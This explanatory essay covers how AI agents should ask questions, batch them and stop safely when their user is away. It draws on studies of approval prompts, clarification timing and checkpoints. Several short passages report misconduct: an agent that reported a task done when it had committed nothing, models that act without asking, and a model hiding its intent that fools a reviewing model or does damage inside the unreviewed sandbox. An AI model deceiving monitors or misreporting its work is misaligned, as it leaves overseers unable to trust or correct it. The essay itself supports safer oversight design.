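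Whether a model makes a good approver depends partly on how well people do the same job. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, while auto mode, which uses a model as the approver, blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Outside the experiment, Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the whole plans Claude presents.

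The testers worked in an artificial environment with nothing of their own at risk, so a developer guarding a real shop's database might do better than 13.6%. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user had not asked for appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. That comparison is weaker evidence, since users choose their mode and may do different work in each. But the 97% approval rate and the decline over a session both suggest that someone clicking through prompts is a poor check.

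The remaining errors matter more when nobody is there to notice them. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, agrees that constant prompts lead people to approve without reading, but notes that auto mode would still have let through 11% of the dangerous commands. He also wants independent confirmation of Anthropic's results on attacks hidden in web pages or files. Trębacz and colleagues report that testers found ways to mislead OpenAI's reviewer into approving commands. They also warn that a model hiding its intentions could write a request that looks harmless, or do its damage inside the sandbox, which the reviewer does not check.

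A second model that reviews the agent's actions can replace the person who gives approvals, but it leaves most requests for answers unresolved. It does little for the developer with the address records, because it can judge whether an action is within bounds but can't tell any better than the first model what the developer wants done with the single-line addresses. In Codex, if the agent splits the addresses inside the project folder, the action stays in the sandbox and is never reviewed. The reviewer would become useful later in the night if, for example, the agent tried to delete the old records.

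### Browser agents and a user at the screen

An agent that works in a web browser often acts on live sites through the user's own accounts, and the user should do some of the steps in person. *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (Feng, Kim and colleagues, 2025) analysed 22 agent systems and described two ways for a person to regain control. Interruption pauses or stops the agent, while takeover also lets the user work directly in the environment the agent was using.

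OpenAI's Operator, a browser agent that the company later merged into ChatGPT agent, asked users to take over for logins and payments. The user typed the password or card number in the agent's browser, then handed control back. This is the closest thing agents currently do to a takeover request in a car, because the person does the next part of the task by hand, in the same browser and from the point where the agent stopped.

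Operator and ChatGPT agent also have a watch mode for sensitive sites such as email and banking, which requires the user's direct supervision and pauses the agent if the user looks away. This resembles a Level 2 car. Feng and colleagues compare it to Tesla's driver assistance, arguing that requiring drivers to keep their hands on the wheel doesn't make them pay attention, and that a user in front of a browser may be just as distracted. They also say it is hard to decide when to require supervision. If the agent fails to recognize a sensitive page, it acts there unsupervised, and if it demands attention too often, the user gets little work out of it.

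If the user takes over while the agent is submitting a form, the system has to abort the submission, finish it or undo it. Feng and colleagues treat this choice as an open design question.

All of this assumes the user is at the screen. If the agent had reached a login page at 18:40, neither takeover nor watch mode would have helped. It would have had to wait for the developer or continue with work that needed no login.

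### How long agents run and how often they ask

The best-known figures come from Anthropic's autonomy study of February 2026, which uses turn length to gauge how independently Claude works. Anthropic acknowledges that this measure is imperfect, since a faster model does the same work in a shorter turn. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) allows a comparison, with almost 18,000 coding sessions from more than 700 public software projects whose developers had agreed to publish their session logs. The figures below, from both sources, cover interactive use of Claude Code.

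| | Anthropic | Baumann and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Period | Autumn 2025 to early 2026 | Eight months to September 2026 |
| Median turn | About 45 seconds | About 20 seconds |
| Length that one turn in 1,000 exceeds | More than 45 minutes in early January | 55 minutes |
| Turns that users interrupt | 5% for new users, about 9% for experienced ones | 3.5% to 5.2%, depending on how much of the code the agent writes |

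Both sources show that nearly all turns are short and a few are very long. The longest turns have not grown steadily. Anthropic saw them shorten somewhat after mid-January, when its number of users was doubling, and suggests that newcomers and a return to narrower tasks after the holidays explain it. The 55-minute figure in SWE-chat comes from a different population, so it doesn't prove that turns have lengthened since.

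The two studies differ on how often agents ask for clarification. Anthropic found that Claude stops to ask more often than users interrupt it, and more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Baumann and colleagues found that Claude Code asks in only about 3% of turns, less often than users interrupt it, and they call the gap between the two studies surprising. Differences in the developers, tasks or definitions of a clarifying question may explain it. Anthropic's breakdown of why Claude stops doesn't resolve the difference, because it gives the share of stops for each reason, not how often Claude asks.

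In SWE-chat, users pushed back on what the agent had done after roughly 46% of their prompts, by correcting it, rejecting the result or reporting a failure. Baumann and colleagues conclude that agents may be gaining autonomy faster than they are learning when to seek guidance, and that users make up for it by checking. When the agent works alone overnight, nobody corrects it. If it misreads the single-line addresses at 18:40 and doesn't ask, each later step builds on the mistake until 08:30.

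Anthropic's wider sample covers nearly a million tool calls from software that other companies build on its models. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 87% of the calls on the simplest tasks but 67% on the most complex. Both figures are upper bounds because Claude classified the calls and sometimes saw human involvement where there was none. The difference still suggests that people are involved less often in harder and longer tasks.

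Later data are less informative about absent users than their size suggests. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. A typical session had about four turns, and each prompt set off around ten actions on average and sometimes more than 100. The analysis leaves out non-interactive use, which Anthropic calls a substantial share of activity and which would include many unattended jobs. According to Anthropic's announcement of auto mode, the self-driving company Nuro runs such jobs, with research agents that work overnight and return finished code changes for review by morning.

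Neither Anthropic's autonomy study nor SWE-chat reports how long an agent's questions wait for an answer. SWE-chat does report the agent's working time excluding time spent waiting for the user, and this closely tracks total session length. That hints that long waits are uncommon in its data, but it gives no figure for any single question, and people who sit through a coding session are not the ones who leave questions overnight. The 13 hours and 50 minutes in the address example follow from one developer's working hours and are not a measured typical value.

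## When should an agent ask, and when should its questions be batched?

A message to the developer's phone at 18:40 might have settled the question about the single-line addresses within minutes, but it would have interrupted their evening. Waiting until 08:30 avoids the interruption but causes the problems already described. The better choice depends on how useful the answer is, how disruptive the interruption is, and how much harm each hour of waiting does.

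### Weighing an interruption against a delay

*Attention-Sensitive Alerting* (Horvitz, Jacobs and Hovel, 2013), a 1999 conference paper from Microsoft that later went online, proposed a rule for when a computer should announce a new email, weighing the disruption of an alert against the harm of delay. The disruption depends on what the person is doing, which the computer can only estimate from clues such as the calendar, the keyboard and the sound in the office. It multiplies the probability of each possible activity by how disruptive an alert would be during that activity, and adds up the results. The harm of delay is an estimated loss per hour for as long as the message goes unread.

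People also check their email without being prompted. Horvitz and colleagues call the time between these checks the inspection interval. An alert can prevent only the loss that would build up before the next unprompted check, so the computer should send it only if that loss outweighs the disruption.

Suppose each hour of delay on the address question sets the developer back by the equivalent of 2 minutes of work, and a message in the evening sets them back by 20. At 18:40 the next check is almost 14 hours away, so an alert would prevent a loss of about 28 minutes and the agent should send it. At 08:00 the next morning an alert would prevent a loss of only one minute, so the agent should leave the question for the developer to find.

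The same reasoning can justify sending several messages together. Three questions that would each prevent a loss of 10 minutes aren't worth three interruptions of 20 minutes. A single alert containing all three prevents a loss of 30 minutes, so it is worth sending even if the longer message extends the interruption to 25. Horvitz and colleagues warn that adding up the savings this way can overstate the benefit, because messages that arrive close together often concern the same thing.

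The computer in this work could only deliver the email or hold it, while an agent with a question can also look for the answer itself or get on with other parts of the job.

### Searching, working or asking

In *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, Wang, Liu and Wang (2026) modeled this wider choice mathematically. In their running example, a manager has several agents, each handling one purchase. An agent doesn't know the longest delivery time the manager will accept. The answer may be in earlier orders, or only the manager may know it.

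In each time period, an agent can search the records once or do one unit of work that doesn't depend on the missing fact, such as comparing suppliers' prices. It can also send the manager a question and keep searching or working while it waits. The manager is available in each period with probability *a* and answers at most one question per period. Each unfinished task costs *w* per period, and each search costs *c*. Each question costs *κ* to send, for the interruption, and *η* to answer, for the manager's time.

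Each failed search makes it less likely that the records hold the answer. Let *p* be the probability that the answer is in the records, and *α* the probability that one search finds it if it is there. After *k* failures, the chance that the next search succeeds is:

q(k) = pα(1 − α)ᵏ / (1 − p + p(1 − α)ᵏ)

The numerator is the probability that the answer is there, the first *k* searches miss it, and the next one finds it. The denominator is the probability that the first *k* searches all fail, either because the answer isn't there or because they missed it.

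An agent that has finished its other work and already has a question pending should search again, in a period when the manager is away, only if:

q(k) × (η + w/a) > c

A successful search saves the manager's answering time, *η*, and avoids the expected wait for the manager. If the manager is available with probability *a* in each period, that wait averages 1/*a* periods, with a loss of *w* per period.

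In Wang and colleagues' numerical example, *w* and *η* are 1, *a* is 0.5, *c* is 0.1, *p* is 0.6 and *α* is 0.5. A successful search therefore saves 1 + 1/0.5 = 3, and the agent compares values like those in the third column below with a search cost of 0.1.

| Failed searches so far | Chance that the next one succeeds | Expected saving | Search again? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 0.90 | Yes |
| 1 | 21% | 0.64 | Yes |
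| 2 | 14% | 0.41 | Yes |
| 3 | 8% | 0.24 | Yes |
| 4 | 4% | 0.13 | Yes |
| 5 | 2% | 0.07 | No |

The agent stops after five failed searches. If the manager were available in only one period out of twenty, a successful search would save 21 instead of 3, and the agent should continue until eight searches had failed. An agent should therefore search more when it expects to wait longer for its user.

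When the agent should ask depends on the interruption cost *κ*. If *κ* is 1.5 or less, the agent should ask at once and search while it waits. It should ask after one failed search if *κ* is 3, after three if *κ* is 8, and after six if *κ* is 60. Six is one more search than it would make with a question already pending, because finding the answer before asking avoids the interruption entirely.

### Why spare work makes it right to ask sooner

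Wang and colleagues prove that an agent can have more reason to ask someone a question when it has other work to do. They compare two tasks that are identical except that one still has a unit of independent work, and they assume that a single search settles whether the records hold the answer.

If *w*, *κ* and *η* are 1, *c* is 0.1, and *a* and *p* are both 0.5, an agent with no other work should search first, because the average loss is 3.1 for searching first and 3.3 for asking first. With one unit of work left, it should ask first, because the average loss is 3.6 for searching first and 3.55 for asking first. This change raises the chance that the manager ends up answering a question from 50% to 75%.

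An agent with other work left can do it while waiting for the manager's answer, whereas searching for the answer would delay that work. An agent with nothing else to do loses no working time by searching.

The difference in cost is small here, and with these costs the effect appears only when *p* is between 0.42 and 0.525. Wang and colleagues also checked cases with repeated searches and more work. In at least 88% of them, one more unit of work raised the expected number of answers. For the developer with the address records, the result is a reason to send the question at 18:40. Two thirds of the records don't depend on the answer, so the agent has two hours of work it can do while it waits for any reply.

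The agent should also be able to withdraw its question. If at 21:00 it finds a project note saying that old addresses must stay on one line, the developer shouldn't spend time on the question at 08:30. Some interfaces treat asking as a handoff and end the agent's search, so an agent with a promising search delays its question.

With the same numbers and one unit of work left, allowing withdrawal lowers the expected cost from 3.60 to 3.55. Finishing sooner saves 0.75 and searching less saves 0.05, while extra interruptions add 0.50 and extra answers add 0.25. The total cost falls even though the manager answers more questions, so Wang and colleagues advise against judging an agent by how rarely it asks. Withdrawal also lowered the cost in every other setting they tried.

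### Which question should the person answer first?

A person with several agents needs to know which question to open first. Wang and colleagues prove that no method of scoring the questions always puts the best one first if it uses only facts about each question's own task, such as how urgent it is and how likely the agent is to find the answer alone.

In the counterexample, the person is always available but answers one question at a time. Task A has a delay cost of 4 per period, and its agent has a 75% chance of finding the answer in the records. Task B has a delay cost of 1, and its agent has a 10% chance of finding its answer there. Task C has a delay cost of 0.5, and only the person can resolve it.

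| Tasks waiting | Total cost if the person answers A first | Total cost if the person answers B first |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 6.100 | 6.135 |
| A, B and C | 7.650 | 7.360 |

When only A and B are waiting, the person should answer A, the urgent task, first. If C is waiting too, answering A first would probably leave both B and C queuing. It is then better to answer B while A's agent searches, because the search will probably succeed and leave the person free for C. A and B are the same in both cases, so no score based on each task alone could give the right order in both.

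Calculating the best order exactly becomes impractical with more than a few tasks, so Wang and colleagues solve each task alone and each pair of tasks sharing one person. The extra delay penalty from sharing is the pair's price of attention. For example, if the manager is available half the time and two stalled tasks have delay penalties of 4 and 1 per period, the task with the smaller penalty goes second and waits two extra periods on average, so the price is 2. Their Pairwise Coordination Policy adds the single-task penalties to the pair prices, and in each period picks the plan with the lowest estimated total.

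They tested it on 864 simulated cases with three or four tasks, where they could also calculate the lowest possible cost.

| Policy | Average cost above the minimum | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise Coordination Policy | 0.07% | 1.87% |
| Each agent decides as if it had the person to itself | 1.24% | 21.0% |
| Always ask, never search | 30.9% | 236.2% |
| Work until stuck, search once, then ask | 43.1% | 138.3% |
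| Always ask, in random order | 58.8% | 330.9% |

Most of the improvement over the simple rules comes from each agent properly weighing its own choices to search, work or ask. Coordination between agents adds little on average with three or four tasks, but more in larger groups. With 48 tasks, it saved 12.1% compared with agents that ignored one another. Always asking did worst, at 60.1% above the minimum, when the person was available only a quarter of the time, which is the setting closest to an absent user.

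Wang and colleagues also ran the policies with real agents, based on OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, on procurement tasks with a scripted manager. The agents made no mistakes in extracting prices, calculating costs or choosing suppliers. When the manager was rarely available and searching was expensive, the pairwise policy cost 11.2% less than letting each agent decide alone, but there were only ten sets of tasks and results varied widely across them. When the manager was always available and searching was expensive, the two approaches cost exactly the same.

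The model leaves out two things that matter for unattended work. It assumes the user turns up at random and answers one question per period, whereas a real user may be away all night and then answer ten questions in one sitting. Its agents also never act on a guess, so a late answer only delays them.

### What a late answer is worth

*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, May 2026) showed that when agents guess and carry on, the harm can go beyond lost time. The researchers took 84 task variants, each missing a piece of information, and supplied it partway through the run. The missing piece was a goal (what to produce), an input (where to find the data), a constraint (a rule to follow) or some context.

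The researchers first measured how many actions each AI model needed with complete instructions. They then left out a piece of information and supplied it after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of that number, in a message such as "By the way, please give me the result in CSV format". In comparison runs, the agents had complete instructions from the start or never got the missing piece. The agents couldn't ask questions, so only the timing of the message varied. The study covered more than 6,000 runs with four models, and newer versions have since replaced all four.

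The figures below are the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeded. MCP-Atlas tests how well agents use software tools in short tasks of 6 to 20 actions, and SWE-Bench Pro tests how well they repair real software.

| Missing piece | Known from the start | At 10% | At 30% | At 50% | At 70% | At 90% | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, MCP-Atlas | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
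| Input, MCP-Atlas | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Goal, SWE-Bench Pro | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| Input, SWE-Bench Pro | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.63 |

On MCP-Atlas, a goal supplied at 10% of the run helped almost as much as one supplied at the start, but by 70% it no longer helped. Gulati and colleagues explain this by how much of the work depends on the missing information. In one task, the user wanted data in a spreadsheet format, but the agents assumed a different one. When the correction came at 50%, two of the three models had to discard several steps. At 90%, all three had already finished in the wrong format.

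A missing input does less damage than an unclear goal because the agent can often find the input itself. Agents that didn't know which database table held the customer records listed the tables, looked inside them and usually found the right one. Gulati and colleagues therefore recommend settling goals within the first few actions and asking about inputs before the halfway point.

The advice about goals rests mainly on MCP-Atlas. In the coding tasks, a goal supplied 90% of the way through the run still raised success from 0.46 to 0.71, so a late answer was far better than none. On a third benchmark, which simulates office work, the timing of a goal made no reliable difference, perhaps because agents failed most of those tasks even with complete instructions. The advice about inputs is also weaker than it sounds, because on MCP-Atlas, supplying an input 30% of the way through the run was only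 slightly better than never supplying it.

The paper's summary also claims that any clarification after the halfway point leaves the agent worse off than never asking. The table shows this clearly only for inputs on MCP-Atlas at 90%. In the coding tasks, late clarification of either goals or inputs leaves the agent better off than never asking. Late answers can still sometimes do harm. When agents learned halfway through a budget report that the figures should be in thousands, some introduced rounding errors while converting what they had written.

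In another 300 sessions on the office tasks, Gulati and colleagues let three of the models ask questions and told them that important information might be missing. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, at the halfway point, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. On MCP-Atlas, questions at those points would come too late to supply a missing goal. But these sessions used the office tasks, the benchmark where timing mattered least, so they don't show how much the delay hurt the results.

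The address question is closer to a question about the goal than one about an input, because it concerns the form of the finished records. It came up 40 minutes into the job, a quarter of the way through. An agent that sampled the records before converting any could have asked in the first few minutes. Because the developer was leaving at 18:00, starting the job 15 minutes earlier would be better still.

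### Fewer questions or better ones

Asking early doesn't help if the agent asks about everything. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026) tested a hard limit on questions, called an interruption budget. Eight AI models handled customer-service and shopping tasks for simulated users, who revealed their preferences only when asked. The researchers scored both the result and the demand on the user's attention. Each question added one unit of demand, plus up to one more if it was hard to read and up to one more if it wasn't worth asking, for example because the agent could have looked up the answer.

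Agents asked 2.84 questions per session when they had no limit. Limits of one, two and three questions reduced the demand on users' attention by 73%, 52% and 36%, and agents kept between 86% and 94% of their score. But agents that asked nothing also earned much of that score, and the limits preserved 49%, 71% and 80% of the gain from asking questions. An instruction to ask sparingly reduced the demand on attention by only 16%, so the software needs to enforce a limit.

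Zhang and colleagues had two annotators compare 120 pairs of conversations to check whether their attention cost matched what people find tiring. When both conversations had the same number of questions, the annotators found the one with the higher attention cost more tiring in 75% of non-tied judgements. Poor questions explained nearly all of this result. The number of words in the questions predicted the annotators' choices little better than chance.

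Models differed greatly in how well they asked questions. On telephone-support tasks, GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 questions per session and scored 5.5 points higher than when it asked none, while GPT-6 Astra asked 1.6 and scored 31.9 points higher. A limit on questions that suits one model may therefore be wrong for another. Zhang and colleagues also had agents check each proposed question against a record of the user's earlier answers. This reduced the demand on the user's attention by a further 13% with little loss in score, whereas the same check without the record made the questions worse.

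A low limit can also stop an agent from asking questions that the user would have wanted. On the shopping tasks, even agents with no limit discovered only 31% of the requirements the simulated shopper withheld. Agents may also fail to ask for permission when they should. *SAFETY SENTRY* (Chen, Hu and Wang, 2026) tested how well models sort proposed actions into those to carry out, those to ask about and those to refuse. DeepSeek-V3 asked needlessly about fewer than 4% of the actions it should have carried out, but it would have carried out more than 57% of those it should have asked about.

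Zhang and colleagues used simulated users who were always available to reply. When a real user is away, the number of questions matters less than whether the questions are ready when the user returns and whether any of them justifies a call before then.

### Waiting for a good moment

If the user is nearby but busy, the agent can hold its question briefly. Eric Horvitz and other Microsoft researchers studied a method called bounded deferral, in which the computer holds a message until the person is free or a maximum wait runs out. In *Balancing Awareness and Interruption*, Horvitz, Apacible and Subramani recorded 4,803 busy spells among 113 colleagues over three working days. The average spell lasted 43 seconds, and most ended within two minutes. Using a week of email for two other participants, they calculated that a maximum wait of four minutes would have cut alerts during busy spells from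 20 to 4 for one and from 80 to none for the other.

An agent can find the best maximum wait by comparing the loss from waiting one more minute with the loss that minute might avoid. Achloptas and Horvitz show in *Principles of Bounded Deferral for Balancing Information Awareness with Interruption* that if a busy person becomes free at a steady rate λ and an interruption causes a loss *c*, the computer should consider interrupting when the loss from delay starts to grow faster than λ*c*. Suppose a user is in a meeting likely to last about another hour, so that λ is 1 per hour, and an interruption would lose them 10 minutes. As long as delay loses less than 10 minutes per hour, the agent should hold its question until the meeting ends, however long that takes. If the loss will suddenly jump, it should interrupt before the jump.

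People also handle messages better at natural breaks in their work. Iqbal and Bailey (2007), in *Effects of Intelligent Notification Scheduling*, found that holding notifications until such a break reduced frustration and reaction time compared with delivering them at once. Kuo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI*, found a similar pattern among 15 professional developers who used an assistant that offered unrequested suggestions for five days. Developers engaged with 52% of suggestions that arrived just after they had committed finished code. They dismissed 62% of those that arrived mid-task, such as after they had rejected one of the assistant's edits. The study was small, with only 229 suggestions, and a suggestion is easier to ignore than a question that is holding up work.

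When messages are held for hours, the person may worry about what they are missing. Fitz, Kushlev and colleagues (2019), in *Batching smartphone notifications can improve well-being*, randomly assigned 237 smartphone users in India to two weeks of receiving notifications as usual, every hour, three times a day or not at all. Those with three batches a day reported less stress, better concentration and a better mood than those with normal notifications. Hourly batches made almost no difference, and people who got no notifications were more anxious. Iqbal and Horvitz (2010) found that when people turned off their email alerts, some checked their inbox more often and others less.

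This suggests that a user may do better answering an agent's questions at a few set times than getting constant alerts or none. But most phone notifications don't hold up anyone's work, so Fitz and colleagues' three batches a day don't show how often an agent's user should check in.

### How often to check in

A formula that factories use to plan production can give a rough answer. A factory that must reset a machine before making each kind of part can make larger lots to reset it less often, but then has to store more parts. Similarly, a user can visit an agent less often, but its questions then wait longer.

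The following example is illustrative. Each visit costs the user *S* minutes before they answer anything, mostly to work out what the agents have been doing. Questions arrive at a rate of *L* per hour, and each question costs *h* minutes for every hour it waits. If the user visits every *T* hours, visits cost *S*/*T* minutes per hour. A question waits *T*/2 hours on average, so waiting costs *LhT*/2 minutes per hour. The total is lowest when the two costs are equal, which gives:

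T = √(2S / (Lh))

If each visit takes 15 minutes, the agent has two questions an hour, and each question loses 3 minutes for every hour it waits, *T* is the square root of 5, or about 2.2 hours. The user then finds four or five questions at each visit, and the total time lost is about 13 minutes per hour. If better notes from the agent cut each visit to 2 minutes, the best interval falls to about 49 minutes and the time lost to about 5 minutes per hour.

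| Interval between visits, with S = 15 | Cost of visits per hour | Cost of waiting per hour | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 15.0 minutes | 3.0 minutes | 18.0 minutes |
| 2.2 hours | 6.7 minutes | 6.7 minutes | 13.4 minutes |
| 4 hours | 3.8 minutes | 12.0 minutes | 15.8 minutes |
| 14 hours | 1.1 minutes | 42.0 minutes | 43.1 minutes |

The interval doesn't need to be exact, because the total changes slowly near its lowest point. If the user comes back after four hours instead of 2.2, the total is only about 17% higher. After a 14-hour absence, it is more than three times the minimum. At these rates, staying away that long would be best only if each visit took almost ten hours.

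Asking fewer questions also helps. If an agent asks one question every 10 hours and the other values are unchanged, the best interval is 10 hours, which is close to a night's absence. An agent that searches well and asks only worthwhile questions can therefore be left alone with less loss.

### Questions that lose value unevenly

The formula assumes that each hour of waiting does the same harm. That is roughly true when an agent stops and waits, because each hour delays the job by an hour. The assumption fails when the agent keeps working from a guess about the goal.

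Suppose a goal question comes up at the start of a job lasting 2 hours and 40 minutes, and the user visits every 2.2 hours. On average the answer arrives after 67 minutes, 42% of the way through. In the MCP-Atlas tasks, an agent's success rate was 0.78 when it got its goal at 10% of the run, 0.50 to 0.44 when it got it between 30% and 50%, and 0.40 when it never got it. If a longer job behaved the same way, the answer would lose most of its value during the wait for an ordinary visit. A user who had missed the first half hour would then have less reason to hurry back, because little of that value would remain.

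Averaging over such losses gives a misleading interval. It is better to ask goal questions separately, either before the user leaves or by interrupting them in the first few minutes. Questions about inputs can more safely wait for the user's next visit, especially while the agent is still searching. This relies on the agent recognising which kind of question it has, which Gulati and colleagues didn't test.

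Other questions can go unanswered for hours with almost no loss, and then the loss jumps. The shop's delivery labels are due at 07:00, so a visit at 08:30 is too late to catch a wrong guess about the addresses, even if the average interval between visits is sensible. Under Achloptas and Horvitz's rule, the agent would interrupt the developer before the loss jumps. The developer also needs time to reply and correct the records, so the alert should go out well before 07:00, preferably before the developer goes to bed.

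## Can the work stop safely if nobody answers?

If the developer never sees an evening message about the addresses, the agent has to leave the work in some state until 08:30. A safe stop is a state in which the work can wait indefinitely without harm and from which someone can later resume or reverse it. It is the agent's equivalent of a car's minimal risk condition.

Switching the agent off does not guarantee a safe state. The EU's AI Act requires a stop procedure that lets a high-risk system "come to a halt in a safe state", and *ARC-2* (2026) connects this wording to the minimal risk condition. It sets out a staged stop for machines that work near people. The machine slows down, continues its current action to a safe intermediate point, such as returning a patient to a supported position, and then asks a qualified operator to take over. If the operator doesn't do so in time, the machine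 makes a controlled stop. An agent halfway through rewriting a batch of records should likewise finish the batch before it stops.

### When pausing costs almost nothing

Coding agents often work on a branch, a separate line of changes that doesn't affect the main version of the software until someone merges it. If an agent stops with half a feature written on a branch, the website keeps running, colleagues keep working, and the only loss is the delay. A draft report in the agent's own folder can also wait.

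Pausing costs more once the agent has changed something other people rely on, or has started something that continues without it:

- Half-converted records break programs that expect a single layout.
- A lock prevents other programs from changing a record while one program works on it. If the agent locks the address table and then waits for an answer, customers can't correct their addresses until morning.
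- A job on a rented server keeps running after the agent that started it has stopped. At €12 an hour, it would cost about €166 between 18:40 and 08:30.
- An airline may hold a fare only until midnight, so an agent that waits for approval loses it.
- If the agent has emailed 400 of 1,000 customers about a price change, the other 600 still expect the old price.

### A test for a safe stop

An agent has reached a safe stop if it meets three conditions:

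1. Nothing with outside effects is still running, including jobs on other machines and messages scheduled for later.
2. Everyone else can keep working.
3. Someone can resume the work or reverse it, which requires both the work itself and a reliable record of how far it got.

These conditions must hold for the user's whole absence. Half-converted addresses may do no harm at 18:40, when the shop has finished shipping for the day, but the label printer will use them at 07:00. The agent therefore has to check, before it stops, what is due to happen while the user is away.

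Users can often arrange an agent's work beforehand so that it can stop safely at almost any point. The agent therefore rarely has to accept an outcome as bad as a car stopped in a live lane. Software engineers developed most of the techniques for this long before AI agents existed.

### Checkpoints and rollback

A checkpoint is a saved record of finished work from which an agent can restart. *Long-running Agents* (Osmani, 2026) gives the example of an agent that works through 200 documents in four hours and hits an error on the next one. Without a checkpoint, it starts again from the first document. Osmani recommends saving after a fixed number of units of work, less often than after every step but more often than only at the end.

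Suppose the shop has 60,000 address records and the agent has converted 30,000 of them by 18:40. At that rate, a batch of 1,000 takes about 80 seconds, so if the agent saves a checkpoint after each batch, a crash loses at most about 80 seconds of work. The agent should save the checkpoint and the batch in one transaction, a group of changes that the database applies either completely or not at all. Otherwise, a crash can leave a checkpoint that counts records the agent never saved.

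The blog post *My AI Agent Said It Was Done. It Hadn't Done Anything* describes a coding agent whose developer had told it not to commit code (save it to the branch) until its tests passed. The agent reached its turn limit before committing anything. When the developer resumed the task, the new run found an empty branch and a nearly complete to-do list, ticked off the last item and reported success. Failed runs now commit whatever code they have, and resumed runs first compare the to-do list with the branch.

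The latest checkpoint is sometimes the wrong one to resume from. In an example from *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents* (2026), checkpoint A contains an approved version of a document and checkpoint B contains a later edit that failed a check. If the agent then crashes, it should resume from A, provided the approval still applies.

Rollback means returning to an earlier checkpoint. It works well for files, but it can't reverse what the agent has done elsewhere. If an agent pays an invoice and the software restores the agent to a checkpoint from before the payment, the agent has no record of paying and may pay again. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, cites a security analysis that produced such double payments in existing agent software. The remedy is to keep a log of outside actions that rollback doesn't erase, so the agent can look up what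 it has already done.

Even with a log, it can be unclear whether an action succeeded. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) points out that an error message does not prove that the action failed. A bank, for example, may have processed a payment even though its confirmation never arrived, so the agent has to check with the bank before it tries again. Few designs do this. *Always-On Agents* (2026) reviewed 435 works on agents that keep information between sessions and found that only 27 offered any form of rollback.

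### Keeping old and new side by side

Database conversions have no easy undo, because software that needs a deleted field stops working. The software blogger paddo (2026), in *The Rollback Is the Product*, advises adding the new field before removing the old one, and leaving both in use long enough for people to change their minds. For the addresses, this would take six steps:

1. The developer adds empty fields for street, town and postcode, and keeps the old address field. No program reads the new fields yet.
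2. The developer changes the website so that it saves every new or edited address in both layouts.
3. The agent fills in the new fields for existing customers, batch by batch, and skips any record that the website has already updated.
4. The agent compares the two layouts and lists any mismatches.
5. The developer switches other programs to the new fields one at a time, starting with the least important. If something goes wrong, they switch that program back.
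6. A few weeks later, the developer deletes the old field.

The agent can stop between any two batches, and only the final step destroys information. But the developer has to change the website before the agent starts and keep two copies of every address consistent for weeks. If nobody uses the records overnight, it is simpler to let the agent convert a separate copy and swap it in the next day.

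### Compensating for steps that cannot be undone

Some steps affect people and companies outside the database. A method that now helps with these steps comes from Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem's *SAGAS* (1987), which addressed a different problem. Long database transactions held resources for so long that short ones had to wait. *SAGAS* proposed splitting a long transaction into a sequence of shorter ones. The database guarantees that either all of them finish or compensating transactions run to amend the part that did. Each step normally has its own compensating transaction, and these run in reverse order.

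Suppose an agent organising a workshop books a room, orders lunch for 30 people and emails the invitations. If the user then rejects the date, the agent cancels the room and lunch and sends a cancellation email. Cancelling the room and lunch may cost a fee at most. The invitations are harder to undo, since some guests may already have bought train tickets. A compensating action can also fail, for example if the caterer has stopped accepting cancellations.

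A saga compensates for earlier steps when a later one fails, but an unanswered question is not a failure. Cancelling the room at midnight because the user is asleep would do more harm than keeping it. If the venue allows free cancellation until noon on Friday, the agent can hold the booking until Friday morning and cancel then only if the user still hasn't answered.

Sagas are harder to use with agents because nobody writes out an agent's steps in advance. SagaLLM relies on prompting the model for some operations, which *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) criticises because a model can invent things. RAC instead works from a log of the agent's actions.

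### Locks that expire

An agent can lock records with a lock that expires after ten minutes, and renew it every few minutes while it works. If the agent stops for any reason, the lock expires within ten minutes and other programs can change the records again.

An agent that resumes after its lock has lapsed may carry on as if it still held the lock. A similar fault, with no AI agent involved, brought down part of Amazon's cloud service on 19 October 2025. As paddo describes it, Amazon was running two copies of a program that maintains network addresses. One copy stalled, then resumed and applied an old plan after the other had applied a newer one. The other copy then ran a cleanup and deleted the record that had just gone live. Amazon's DynamoDB database was down for nearly three hours, and the knock-on effects lasted about fourteen hours.

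Engineers commonly prevent a process from making changes under an expired lock by giving each new lock a higher number and having the database reject any change that carries an old number. An agent that has waited all night for approval needs a similar check, because the records may have changed since it asked.

### Asking before the first irreversible step

An agent can often leave the steps it can't reverse, such as paying, publishing, sending and permanently deleting, until the end of the job. If it asks just before the first of them, it can do all the other work while the user is away. *Can You Undo It?* stresses that restoring a file doesn't undo a disclosure. If an agent uploads customer data to an outside service and then deletes it, someone may already have copied it, so uploading belongs with the irreversible steps.

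Software can enforce this order with an outbox, which holds emails, payments and other outgoing actions until they pass a check. Cordon, a system described in the *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* survey, uses an outbox this way and makes its changes to a shadow copy.

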